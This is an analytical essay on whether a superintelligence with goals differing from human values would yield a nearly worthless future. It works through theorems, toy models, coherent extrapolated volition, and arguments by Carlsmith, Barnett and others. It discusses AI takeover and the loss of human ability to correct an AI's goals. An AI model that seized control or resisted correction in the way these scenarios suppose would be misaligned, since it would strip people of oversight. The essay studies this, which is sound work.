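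The argument for expecting a worthless future is that a superintelligence could choose from vastly more arrangements of matter than are available in ordinary life. In ordinary life, actions that advance an AI's goals may also advance human values, because most available actions affect both in similar ways. If nothing connects the two sets of values across the larger range, people should expect the arrangement that is best for the AI to be about as valuable to them as a random arrangement of the same matter, which means almost worthless.

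This argument requires that the connection disappear completely. An AI that shares nine human values out of ten still has good reason to produce many things people want, so its favourite universe wouldn't look random to them. The argument also assumes that a random universe would disappoint people. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might be fairly content with it, since rocks and dust don't suffer.

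### A theorem about neglected goods

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what can happen when a robot's goal omits some of what a person values. In its model, the person cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and their utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so the world must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute sᵢ has a floor, bᵢ, below which it can't fall. The person gives the robot a goal that mentions only J < L of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

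If the world eventually settles into a fixed state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one in its goal, so the world wouldn't have settled yet.

This needn't be a disaster, because the floors might be comfortable. The main theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is as bad as anyone cares to specify. For any level of utility u, however low, the robot eventually brings utility down to u or less if two things are true:

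- For every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one attribute missing from the goal has a low enough floor. How low it must be depends on u and on the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the guarantee needs compactness. Without it, the robot could pursue some incomplete goal forever while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

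Diminishing returns are one way to get a compact set. The relevant quantity is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the extra utility from an attribute per unit of resources spent on it. The set is compact if this quantity never rises and approaches zero as the attribute increases, as long as U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

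Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but its goal includes only the first two. Utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and wellbeing start at 7, so utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 and the other two at zero, for a utility of 14.1. The designers would have done better to leave the system off, but they still get 71% of the best possible result. Utility could fall without limit only if something like community wellbeing could turn into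 worse and worse misery.

One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought that the theorems relied heavily on the assumptions about everything always rising, and that a hurried reader might think they proved more than they do. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) also records a concern about whether the theorems apply to real systems. For a superintelligence, the assumption that every good competes for the same resources is plausible for happy lives, which need matter and energy. It is less plausible for variety, which the AI might be able to include using almost no extra resources.

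In the model, the person can also remedy the problem by repeatedly giving the robot new goals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the outcome as long as the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world too quickly or prevent the person from revising its goal. After a takeover, people could no longer revise the AI's goal, so they would have to use this remedy earlier.

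### Goods that add and goods that multiply

Suppose a budget of 1 can go to ten goods, and the best plan spends a tenth on each. An AI leaves out the tenth good and divides the budget equally among the other nine. If the value of the future is the product of the ten amounts, it is

(1/9)⁹ × 0 = 0.

If the value is instead the sum of their square roots, the best plan gives 10 × √0.1 ≈ 3.16 and the AI's plan gives 9 × √(1/9) = 3, so the same omission leaves about 95% of the value rather than none.

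The table also includes plans that spend a little on the tenth good and divide the rest equally.

| Share of the budget for the tenth good | Value left if the goods multiply | Value left if their square roots add |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 24% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 96% |
| Nothing | 0% | 95% |

A long list of human values isn't enough to show that value is fragile, because fragility depends on how those values combine. If the value of a future were the sum of the square roots of a thousand goods, losing any one of them would hardly matter. But if it were the sum of their logarithms, it would fall without limit as any one good approached zero.

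Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of the future may be fairly well described as the product of factors such as freedom and diversity. On their account, a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacked diversity, and so could a diverse world of happy drones because it lacked freedom. They compare this to a person whose life is going very well except for severe depression, which might bring their wellbeing much closer to the average than to that of the most fortunate people.

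In their toy model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their figures fit a model with five factors. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best that people could realistically hope for, is worth about 0.48. A future better than three quarters of all futures is worth 0.034, or 7% as much.

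This model multiplies five factors to get a future's value, and only about 1.5% of futures in it are worth at least half as much as the best realistic one. If value were the average of the same five factors instead, about 69% would be.

The model covers all futures, including those that people run, so it isn't a prediction about AI in particular. It also assumes that the factors are independent. If a civilisation that got freedom right was also likely to get diversity right, good futures would be more common than the model implies.

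Human values probably combine partly by multiplication and partly by addition. Experience looks like a factor, since most other goods seem to be worth little without it. Beauty looks more like a term in a sum, because a world of loving, curious, happy people with no interest in art would lack something but still be well worth having. Yudkowsky's claim requires only a few values to be factors, but it also requires that an AI be likely to miss one of them. The case for that is weaker for an AI that learned about people from their own writing than for one with randomly chosen goals.

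### How closely an AI would have to match human values

LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that a random AI is very unlikely to pursue human values, because they take so much information to specify. Marklund and colleagues try to put a lower limit on how much information about its designers' wishes an AI would need. Their result applies to a very capable AI with a fixed goal that concerns only outcomes. The number of bits it needs is at least

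(1/p) × [v log₂(v/e) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − e))].

Here v is the lowest value that the designers would accept, and e is roughly the value they would get if the AI pursued an arbitrary goal. The AI's chance of being able to bring about a particular outcome varies with its circumstances, and p is the highest average chance for any single outcome. A small p makes the limit high because most outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the AI needs to know about a great many good ones.

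With v at 0.5, e at 0.001 and p at one in a billion, the limit is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the AI might need millions or billions of outcomes. That would be far too much for anyone to supply.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But someone with human values who knows that slavery is wrong on one planet doesn't have to learn it again for the next. They also consider a version in which the AI can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that this would hardly help. That argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable, so if one is impossible, they all are. This seems too pessimistic for broad groups such as "futures without slavery", which people could reach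 in countless ways. The theorem is therefore much better evidence against giving an AI a list of approved outcomes than against teaching it general values.

An AI might also start with slightly wrong values and correct them. Whether two slightly different minds would agree after reflection is a separate question from fragility, which is about where different values lead when agents optimise strongly for them. If an AI began with a distorted idea of friendship but noticed the distortion when it thought more carefully, its future could turn out well even if value was fragile. If value was robust, the future could still be good even after reflection drove the AI's values further from people's. A small initial error leads to ruin only if it survives reflection and value is fragile in that respect. The same two questions arise about differences between people's values.

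### Extreme optimisation, several AIs and slight concern

The paperclip example makes the fragility of human values look more obvious than it is. Paperclips have almost nothing in common with what people value, so even a lazy paperclip maker produces very little of worth to them. A more realistic example is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of all three. When someone asks it to plan a holiday, it will probably do much the same as an AI with the right ideas. The smaller the error in an AI's values, the more unusual its options have to be before the error matters.

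Marklund and colleagues have a similar result, called Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that starts from harmless default behaviour and moves only a limited distance from it in pursuit of an imperfect goal. Under a mild condition, such a goal can contain arbitrarily little information about the designers' wishes and still make the agent more useful than the default. AI companies apply the same idea when they keep a model close to an earlier version during training, or stop training early.

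An AI that was rebuilding galaxies would be very far from any familiar default, but it would not have to pursue one goal to the utmost. It might follow rules about how to act as well as caring about results, or have several conflicting goals. Intelligence makes extreme optimisation possible, but whether an AI would do it depends on its values.

Several AIs might do better than one if they made different mistakes. Suppose ten AIs each control a tenth of the budget, each ignores a different one of the ten goods, and each divides its share equally among the other nine. Every good then gets

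9 × (1/10)/9 = 1/10,

exactly as in the best plan, even though none of the AIs has the right values.

Dividing the future among several AIs that each lack a different good only helps if goods in one place can make up for their absence in another. This might be true of variety, since each AI could repeat itself as long as they all repeated different things, but it isn't true of experience, because a galaxy of unconscious machines gains nothing from conscious minds elsewhere. If the goods have to occur together in the same lives, and their values multiply, then a share missing any one of them is worthless, and so is the total. The AIs might also all ignore the same good because they had the same kind of training. And if their goals were completely alien, ten AIs would only produce more kinds of worthless objects, such as staples and thumbtacks as well as paperclips.

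Many people reasonably hope that a balance of power among AIs would produce a healthier world than a single ruler would. The AIs would have to deal with one another, which might reward honesty and tolerance, and one AI might notice something the others had overlooked. But it is hard to say why that world would suit people whose values none of the AIs shared.

Another possible remedy is for the AI to care slightly about human values. If it gave people 1% of its resources and they spent it all on the neglected good, the future in the ten-goods example would be worth 24% of the best one, even if the goods multiplied. But if it gave them a trillionth, the figure in the debate about slight kindness, the future's value would rise only from zero to about 26 trillionths of the best. If the goods had to occur together, people could at most build a good future with their own trillionth. Enough concern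 to keep everyone alive might therefore do almost nothing to prevent the loss Yudkowsky describes, unless value stops growing much once people have a modest share.

### Complex values and simple futures

In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai accepts that human values are complex but doubts that a good future has to be. He imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human and one more, a wish to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. The alien cares about this far more than about anything else, but he behaves much like a human as long as he can't do it. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe will become very simple, even though his values are at least as complex as ours.

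Dai thinks people might be a little like this alien. Most of their desires, for good food, friends and interesting work, for example, may be easy to satisfy with a galaxy's resources. The few desires that keep growing would then determine how nearly all other resources are used. If so, an AI with only those few values could give people almost all of what they want, and somebody might be able to specify those values by hand. Dai isn't sure whether human values are like this, or what such a future would look like.

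Suppose there are ten goods and 20 billion galaxies within reach. Nine of the goods need just one galaxy each, while the tenth gains the same value from every galaxy spent on it. If the value of the future is the sum of the ten goods, and each of the nine is worth twice as much as one galaxy spent on the tenth, an AI that cares only about the tenth loses about nine parts in 20 billion of the possible value. Yudkowsky's requirement that the future inherit human values in detail would then be far too strict.

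Dai notes that his argument assumes values add together. If one of the nine multiplies the tenth, the AI needs that value too, even though a single galaxy would be enough to satisfy it.

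## Extrapolated human values as the standard of worth

Anyone who says a future is worth little must judge it by some set of values. People's present values aren't a very good standard, because they depend partly on mistakes and often contradict one another. Yudkowsky therefore uses the values people would hold on reflection. He described this standard most fully in his 2004 proposal for an AI's goal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

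### How CEV would work

The AI would begin by modeling the mind of every living person. Yudkowsky includes everyone because he doesn't think the programmers deserve a larger vote than anybody else. He would advise terrorists who were writing a superintelligence and feared getting it wrong to distrust their present beliefs and include people outside their religion, so he thinks he should do the same. Animals would have no vote at first and would count only as far as people cared about them, though people's extrapolated wishes might give chimpanzees a vote later.

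The AI would then predict what people would want if four things were different:

- **They knew more.** Fred, who asked for the wrong box, would ask for the one with the diamond in it.
- **They thought faster.** They would notice better plans, and arguments that might otherwise take them years to find.
- **They were more like the people they wish they were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but really he just hates him. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision once the hatred faded, Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.
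- **They had grown up farther together.** They would have argued with and influenced one another, instead of each reflecting alone.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how much to trust the results. Spread is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

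He weighs the wishes by strength and clarity as well as number, so a weak, muddled preference shared by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also expects hatred to cancel out, because two nations that hate each other want opposite things, while people who love everyone want compatible things.

The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of treasuring cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

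Factory farming is a useful test case because people disagree about whether it is acceptable to raise chickens in crowded sheds for meat. Some who accept it believe chickens hardly suffer, and might change their minds if they knew otherwise. Others might realise, given time, that they would never let anyone treat a dog that way and can't justify the difference. Someone who wishes they could give up meat but likes it too much might count as wanting to stop. Farmers and campaigners would also have had much longer to argue with each other.

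Suppose that after all this, 60% of people still mildly want to keep the farms, 10% strongly want to close them and the rest don't mind. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing the two sides, but the AI could multiply each group's size by the strength of its wish. If the majority's wish has a strength of 1, which the AI halves because of muddle, and the minority's has a strength of 5, the totals are

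0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5,

so the AI would close the farms. It wouldn't make anyone love chickens, because steering people towards something so specific would need much wider agreement. If it couldn't predict what people would conclude, it would leave the decision to them.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, likewise predicts that a small minority could protect animals, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting them in a world with a superintelligence.

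Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point. The AI would find out what people would want in its place, and might then rewrite itself, be replaced by a different system or shut down. He guessed that people would want emergency help and a few background rules, not an AI that managed their lives. If their wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should fail visibly and harmlessly. He also considered appointing a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

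He admitted that the outcome could be terrible. If 80% of people remained selfish after that reflection, they might vote to let anyone create conscious minds on their own computers and torture them. A list of inalienable rights could forbid this, but he refused to include one because he thought if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

### Why Yudkowsky wouldn't try it first

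Arbital recommends CEV only for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and only for their second advanced AI, after the first has removed the immediate danger by carrying out a limited task. An AI with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe, and even a phrase like "knew more" is hard to define. Developers might first have to build an AI that could learn what they meant by their instructions.

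In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky also accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining people's wishes. Bostrom had suggested a kind of parliament in which representatives of different views bargain, and if they can't agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If an empty universe has a value of 0 and heaven a value of 1, the expected value of the random choice is

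0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Everyone else would prefer an empty universe to hell, so the 1% could demand control of everything in return for not creating it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He added that humans probably shouldn't try to implement CEV at their present level of intelligence anyway.

These are problems with building CEV. Even if CEV were far too dangerous to build, it could still be a reasonable standard for judging a future, and the claim about worth depends only on its use as a standard.

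### Whether the claim is trivially true

If "worth" means what human values on reflection would favour, it may seem obvious that a future shaped by other values would be worth less. Let U(x) be the value of a future x by human values on reflection, and let V(x) be its value by the AI's goals. Let h be the best attainable future by human standards and a the best by the AI's. Then

U(a) ≤ U(h)

is true by definition. Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that

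U(a) / U(h) ≈ 0,

and this could be false. In the example with ten goods, ignoring one of them cost people either 5% of the value or all of it, depending on how the goods combined. Both figures use human values as the standard, so choosing that standard doesn't decide the matter.

The reverse ratio, V(h)/V(a), might also be close to zero. A paperclip maker would consider the metal used by a happy human civilisation wasted. Someone could therefore object that Yudkowsky has measured the AI's future by a standard it was never meant to satisfy.

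Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* covers the theory behind his answer, which people are supposed to reach by asking what "right" means. On this theory, "right" refers to whatever the speaker's extrapolated volition would favour, and that standard stays fixed when people's desires change. If someone rewired a calculator to multiply instead of add, 2 + 3 would still be 5. Similarly, if everyone took a pill that made them enjoy murder, murder would still be wrong, because "wrong" refers to the standard people had before they took the pill.

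On this view, the paperclip maker isn't mistaken about what is good, because it isn't trying to find that out, just as a calculator that multiplies isn't doing addition wrong.

Critics reply that defining worth by extrapolated human values only restates a preference. The AI could extrapolate its own goals and use them to define a word, "clipgood". Human civilisation would then lack clipgoodness, and would still lack it if someone changed the AI to like humans. Humans and the AI can each define a fixed standard this way, and neither gives the other a reason to switch.

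The critics are right that the theory provides no neutral reason to prefer the human standard. But unlike a theory that equates rightness with current preferences, it can explain why murder would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it. Yudkowsky himself wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority", and that he wouldn't have to change his opinions if it disagreed with him.

The claim about worth does not need a neutral standard. People deciding whether to build a superintelligence have to judge the outcome by some values, and most would use their own. If Yudkowsky is right about the ratio, they would lose nearly everything they care about, whether or not the AI had any reason to regret it.

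### Values that don't settle

The standard only works if reflection produces reasonably definite values, and people are often confused about what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made.

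Preferences can also be circular. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because onions would have to score higher than themselves. But a helper could still offer all three at once, or make sure that the pizza wasn't poisonous. An AI following CEV would leave toppings alone and act on wishes that people share, such as not being turned into paperclips.

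This reply works even better for the claim about worth than for CEV. People can judge a universe of paperclips to be almost worthless without agreeing on the best future or ranking all the others. But if reflection produced nothing coherent at all, "worth" would have no clear meaning, and neither would Yudkowsky's claim.

The order in which people reflect may matter too. Parfit's work on population ethics suggests an example with three plausible beliefs:

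1. Adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a world worse.
2. Sharing wellbeing equally, in a way that also raises the average, makes a world better.
3. A vast population whose lives are barely worth living is worse than ten billion people who flourish.

If a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living are added to a world of ten billion flourishing people, the first belief implies that the world is no worse. If wellbeing is then shared equally and the average rises slightly, the second belief implies that the world is better. But everyone's life is now barely worth living, and the third belief implies that this world is worse than the original.

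Someone who considered the beliefs one at a time and rejected any that conflicted with those already accepted would always reject the last. Ten unrelated puzzles of this kind would allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sets of final values. A more careful thinker would reconsider the earlier beliefs, but would still need some way to choose between them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia*, asks how much weight people should give to intuitions and how much to simple theories. If there are no objective moral facts, people could reasonably answer differently.

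Yudkowsky expected some of this. In the 2004 essay, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. After years of education he might be able to write one, but slightly different histories would probably lead him to write different ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells that switch on and off, would eventually go blank. Besides helping the hunter-gatherer get what he already wanted, education can give him new desires that he couldn't have understood before. It isn't obvious which of these new desires count as what he really wanted all along.

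### An even deeper atheism

If people's values differ after reflection, the argument against AIs might also apply to other people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this possibility in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), where "atheism" means refusing to trust that some power other than oneself will turn out to be good.

1. If an agent optimises the universe strongly for values slightly different from yours, the result will be worth almost nothing to you.
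2. Whoever controls the future will optimise it strongly.
3. Other people's values differ slightly from yours, and will still differ after reflection.
4. So if almost anyone else controlled the future, it would be worth almost nothing to you.

The first premise relies on the claim that similar values diverge at extremes, as in extremal Goodhart. For the third, Carlsmith draws on what Yudkowsky and Soares say about AIs. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its values, so reflection could take its values in many directions. Soares expects the first advanced AIs to be a mess of conflicting drives, and their final goals to depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this describes people fairly well too.

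Some people would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that weren't real, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of ruined futures. Classical utilitarians care about both happiness and suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups may think alike and read the same blogs, but the classical utilitarians' ideal is a universe full of bliss and the negative utilitarians' is an empty one. Even classical utilitarians might disagree with each other about which kind of pleasure to fill the universe with.

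The argument also applies to your future self. Reading a book or falling in love can slightly change your values, so you couldn't trust yourself next year any more than you could trust other people, and the only safe ruler would be you as you are at this moment.

Carlsmith doesn't believe this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than paperclips, and that all the assumptions behind the argument are open to question. For example, people's values might converge after reflection. If slight differences between people's values turn out not to ruin the future, he thinks that could also help show how much harm slight differences between human and AI values would do.

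The ten goods show why the first premise is too broad. Suppose you would spend a tenth of the budget on each good, but someone else would spend 15% on each of five goods and 5% on each of the others. By your values, their ideal future is worth 97% as much as yours if value is the sum of the square roots of the spending on each good, and 24% as much if value is the product of the spending on each good. Losing three quarters of the value would be terrible, but the remaining quarter is much more than almost nothing. Leaving a good out entirely could still ruin the future.

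People probably differ more often in how much they value things than in whether they value them at all, though Carlsmith's friends may be exceptions. This gives some reason to trust another person over an AI with randomly chosen goals. It gives less reason to trust a person over an AI that learned its values from human writing, because that AI might also differ from people mainly in how much it values things.

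Carlsmith also thinks much of the danger comes from imagining that one agent controls everything. People have never all shared the same values, and they get along partly because none of them has that much power. A commenter pointed out that ordinary population growth also adds people who don't share your values, yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. This is a good argument against fearing everyone with different values, but it is less reassuring about a takeover, because population growth doesn't give any one person control of the galaxies.

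### If moral truths exist

Moral realists believe some things are good regardless of what anyone wants. If they are right, and reason can discover moral truths, an AI might work out what is good and pursue it without inheriting human values. Yudkowsky seems to have believed something similar when he was young. In the 2004 essay, he recalls that a huge philosophical blunder at sixteen led him to think he only needed to create a powerful self-improving AI and send it on its way.

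In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for catastrophe relies on two meanings of "intelligence". The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control requires general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can go with any goal, requires instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. A being with general intelligence can also think about whether its goals are worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon argue that if both claims use "intelligence" in the same sense, at least one is false.

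One reply is that instrumental intelligence could be enough for a takeover if it covered strategy, persuasion and engineering. An AI could also think about its goals without changing them. An AI that cared only about paperclips might use that same value to judge whether paperclips were worth making.

Knowing a moral truth may not motivate an AI either. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe that they ought to give to charity and feel no inclination to. If they are right, an AI could know every moral truth and still make paperclips. If internalism is true, moral beliefs would motivate the AI, but an AI that foresaw this might avoid learning anything that would make it want fewer paperclips. Forethought makes a similar point about people, who might prefer not to learn that morality requires large sacrifices.

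The realist hope therefore depends on several things at once. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that moral truths exist, an 80% chance that a superintelligence would then find them, and a 25% chance that it would act on what it found. The chance that it would adopt good goals this way is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 10%.

The inputs are only illustrative, but they show that someone who doubts this hope can still have reason not to be almost certain that an AI's future would be worthless. The hope would be less reassuring about human survival, because moral truths might favour replacing people with happier beings.

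Realism would also mean that human values on reflection could be the wrong standard. In an essay about C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith discusses Lewis's fear that one generation would gain the power to fix the values of all later ones. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, and thought that people who used this power without being guided by that law would be tyrants. Carlsmith notes that CEV would still give control to the "arbitrary natural preferences" of people now alive, even if it included all of them. He has often argued against realism but isn't sure it is false. He wants people to be able to recognise moral truths if there are any.

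Yudkowsky thought coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) already allowed for any moral argument that would convince every open-minded human, because people's extrapolated selves would accept it. But there might be moral truths that no human would accept even after long reflection, and CEV would miss those.

### How likely people are to converge

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it. If moral realism is true, the right view would probably seem strange to most people, who might not want to follow it. If moral realism is false, nothing obvious would lead people with different starting points to the same moral view.

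People agree about a lot today, but often because the same things serve their different aims. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about fulfilled desires both want people to be healthy. With much better technology, the first might create bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a poor sort of life.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions one degree apart are only 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but nearly 3 kilometres apart after 100 miles. Small moral differences could grow in the same way, though reflection can also bring people together, for example by correcting factual mistakes. So broad agreement among people who have done little moral reflection is weak evidence that they would agree after a great deal more.

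Past moral progress isn't strong evidence that human values will converge. People judge progress by modern values, so the past seems to have been heading towards them. Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church banned polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and organising, which animals such as chickens can't do.

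Superintelligent advisers could correct people's mistakes and show them arguments they would never have found, but people would have to want that kind of advice. Politicians, for example, usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether to change those aims.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most people want only a limited amount for themselves. So far, the evidence for this is modest. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish desires, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, may also have no limit.

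MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a small group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each group might then get nearly everything it wanted without persuading the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could work even if the people who held the right view and wanted to act on it had only a millionth of the power.

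In an earlier book, MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is less than 1% of what it could be. He now estimates 5 to 10%, partly because of arguments like this one.

Compromise would also make Carlsmith's argument less worrying, because groups with different ideals could each use part of the universe to pursue their own. But people with good values would need something to bargain with, and after a takeover they would have little or nothing.

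## Whether minds with other values could make a good future

People who judge the future by human values can still welcome minds that don't share them. Most people think an elephant's life matters, though elephants don't care about music or democracy. If AIs with other values took over, but were conscious and enjoyed what they did, many people might feel that the universe had not been wasted.

### Barnett's utilitarian case

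Barnett argues for something like this in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, where "unaligned" means not sharing human preferences. He judges futures by total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most welfare, no matter whose it is. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but an AI that did so would probably build one. Barnett thinks the usual utilitarian case for making almost any sacrifice to prevent extinction doesn't account for this difference.

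A total utilitarian cares more about whether anyone enjoys getting what an AI wants than about what it wants. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers might take the same pleasure in every new paperclip that a person takes in a luxury watch he has longed for. Both goals are fairly arbitrary, but the pleasure still counts. Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead of pleasant experiences, and on their view the AIs' future might have value even if the AIs weren't conscious.

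Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a brain handles information, which a computer could imitate.

One commenter explained why this argument doesn't persuade many of Yudkowsky's readers. These readers think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, and of joy, curiosity and friendship as some of the goals humans steer towards. On that view, consciousness could have evolved many times in animals without being part of intelligence. The octopus is good evidence that consciousness isn't a human fluke. But octopuses and humans both have neurons and a body to keep alive, and a superintelligence might have neither.

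Counting preferences avoids the puzzle about consciousness but raises others. Carlsmith (*Being nicer than Clippy*) thinks a pure version of this view fails when applied to merely possible people, paperclip makers and especially sadists. If a sadist's preferences count as much as anyone else's, enough sadists could make it right to torture somebody. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that other people's preferences never matter for their own sake, and he thinks writers on AI safety sometimes go too far toward that conclusion.

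Barnett also points out that humans don't aim at the greatest total welfare. Apart from having children, people create conscious beings mostly for food and seldom for those beings' own sake. They would rather preserve a forest than replace it with data centres full of happy minds, and as far as Barnett knows, no country has proposed forcing people to have children in response to falling birth rates. An AI that served humans might spend the universe's resources on making ten billion people very rich, while unaligned AIs might create far more beings with fewer resources each.

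He therefore thinks that, for a total utilitarian, giving AIs human preferences might be worth roughly nothing. He still considers it clearly valuable for people alive today, who want to go on living. He has less sympathy for wanting to preserve the human species apart from the individuals in it, and regards that wish as a prejudice about species.

### Welfare as a by-product

Christiano and Greenblatt both think Barnett's paperclip makers would contribute very little value. In 2018, Christiano wrote that unless you value an AI's goals for their own sake, you shouldn't expect much from the valuable experiences it happens to create along the way, because nobody is trying to create them. Greenblatt made the same point in reply to Barnett, arguing that a computer designed to run wonderful lives might produce vastly more welfare than the same computer managing a factory.

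Let f be the share of resources that a civilisation devotes to welfare, and suppose these resources produce D times as much welfare as the same resources do by accident. If using everything for other purposes would produce 1 unit, the total is

1 − f + fD.

With D at a million, the results are as follows.

| Who controls the resources | Share devoted to welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| AIs that never aim at welfare | None | 1 |
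| Humans, a few of whom aim at it | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| AIs, some of which aim at it | 1% | About 10,000 |

If D is anywhere near that large, the main question is whether humans or AIs would devote more to welfare, and it hardly matters whether AIs enjoy making paperclips. Barnett argues that AIs might devote more, because they will have learned moral ideas from human writing and humans have set a low standard. He adds that an AI that gave itself intense pleasure for purely selfish reasons would still be adding welfare, just as an altruist would.

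Greenblatt doesn't dispute that selfish pleasure counts, but he expects selfish agents to create far fewer beings than agents who want more happy beings to exist. He also doubts that current training methods make AIs want experiences at all. He thinks AIs are more likely to want particular results in the world.

He also expects humans to change. If rich people mainly competed for status, they might bid the price of land on Earth absurdly high. He doubts they would make computing power their main status symbol without a great deal of reflection, and he thinks that reflection would also make them more altruistic. He expects thoughtful humans to converge substantially on values fairly close to his own, but he expects AIs to end up with messier, more specific values.

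MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about convergence count against his argument, but it doesn't require everyone to agree. On the figures above, a thousandth of humanity's resources would be enough to do better than AIs that never aimed at welfare, but not better than AIs that cared about welfare even slightly more than humans do.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's own. An aligned AI weights every human value equally, so Shah's gets a thousandth of the weight. An unaligned AI picks S values at random and weights those equally. Shah's value has an S/1,000,000 chance of being picked and gets a weight of 1/S if it is, so its expected weight is a millionth, whatever S is. The aligned AI is therefore a thousand times better by Shah's standard.

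Barnett's best answer is that the values of an AI trained on human writing aren't random. If it had even a 10% chance of ending up with the thousand human values, the expected weight of Shah's value would be about one in 10,000, and the aligned AI would be only ten times better than this one.

The reply about by-products depends heavily on total utilitarianism, the moral theory that Barnett starts from. A total utilitarian values every further unit of welfare as much as the last, so a trillion contented paperclip makers look negligible compared with the welfare the same matter could have supported. Someone who thinks a future is already very good once it contains a trillion contented lives would be less disappointed.

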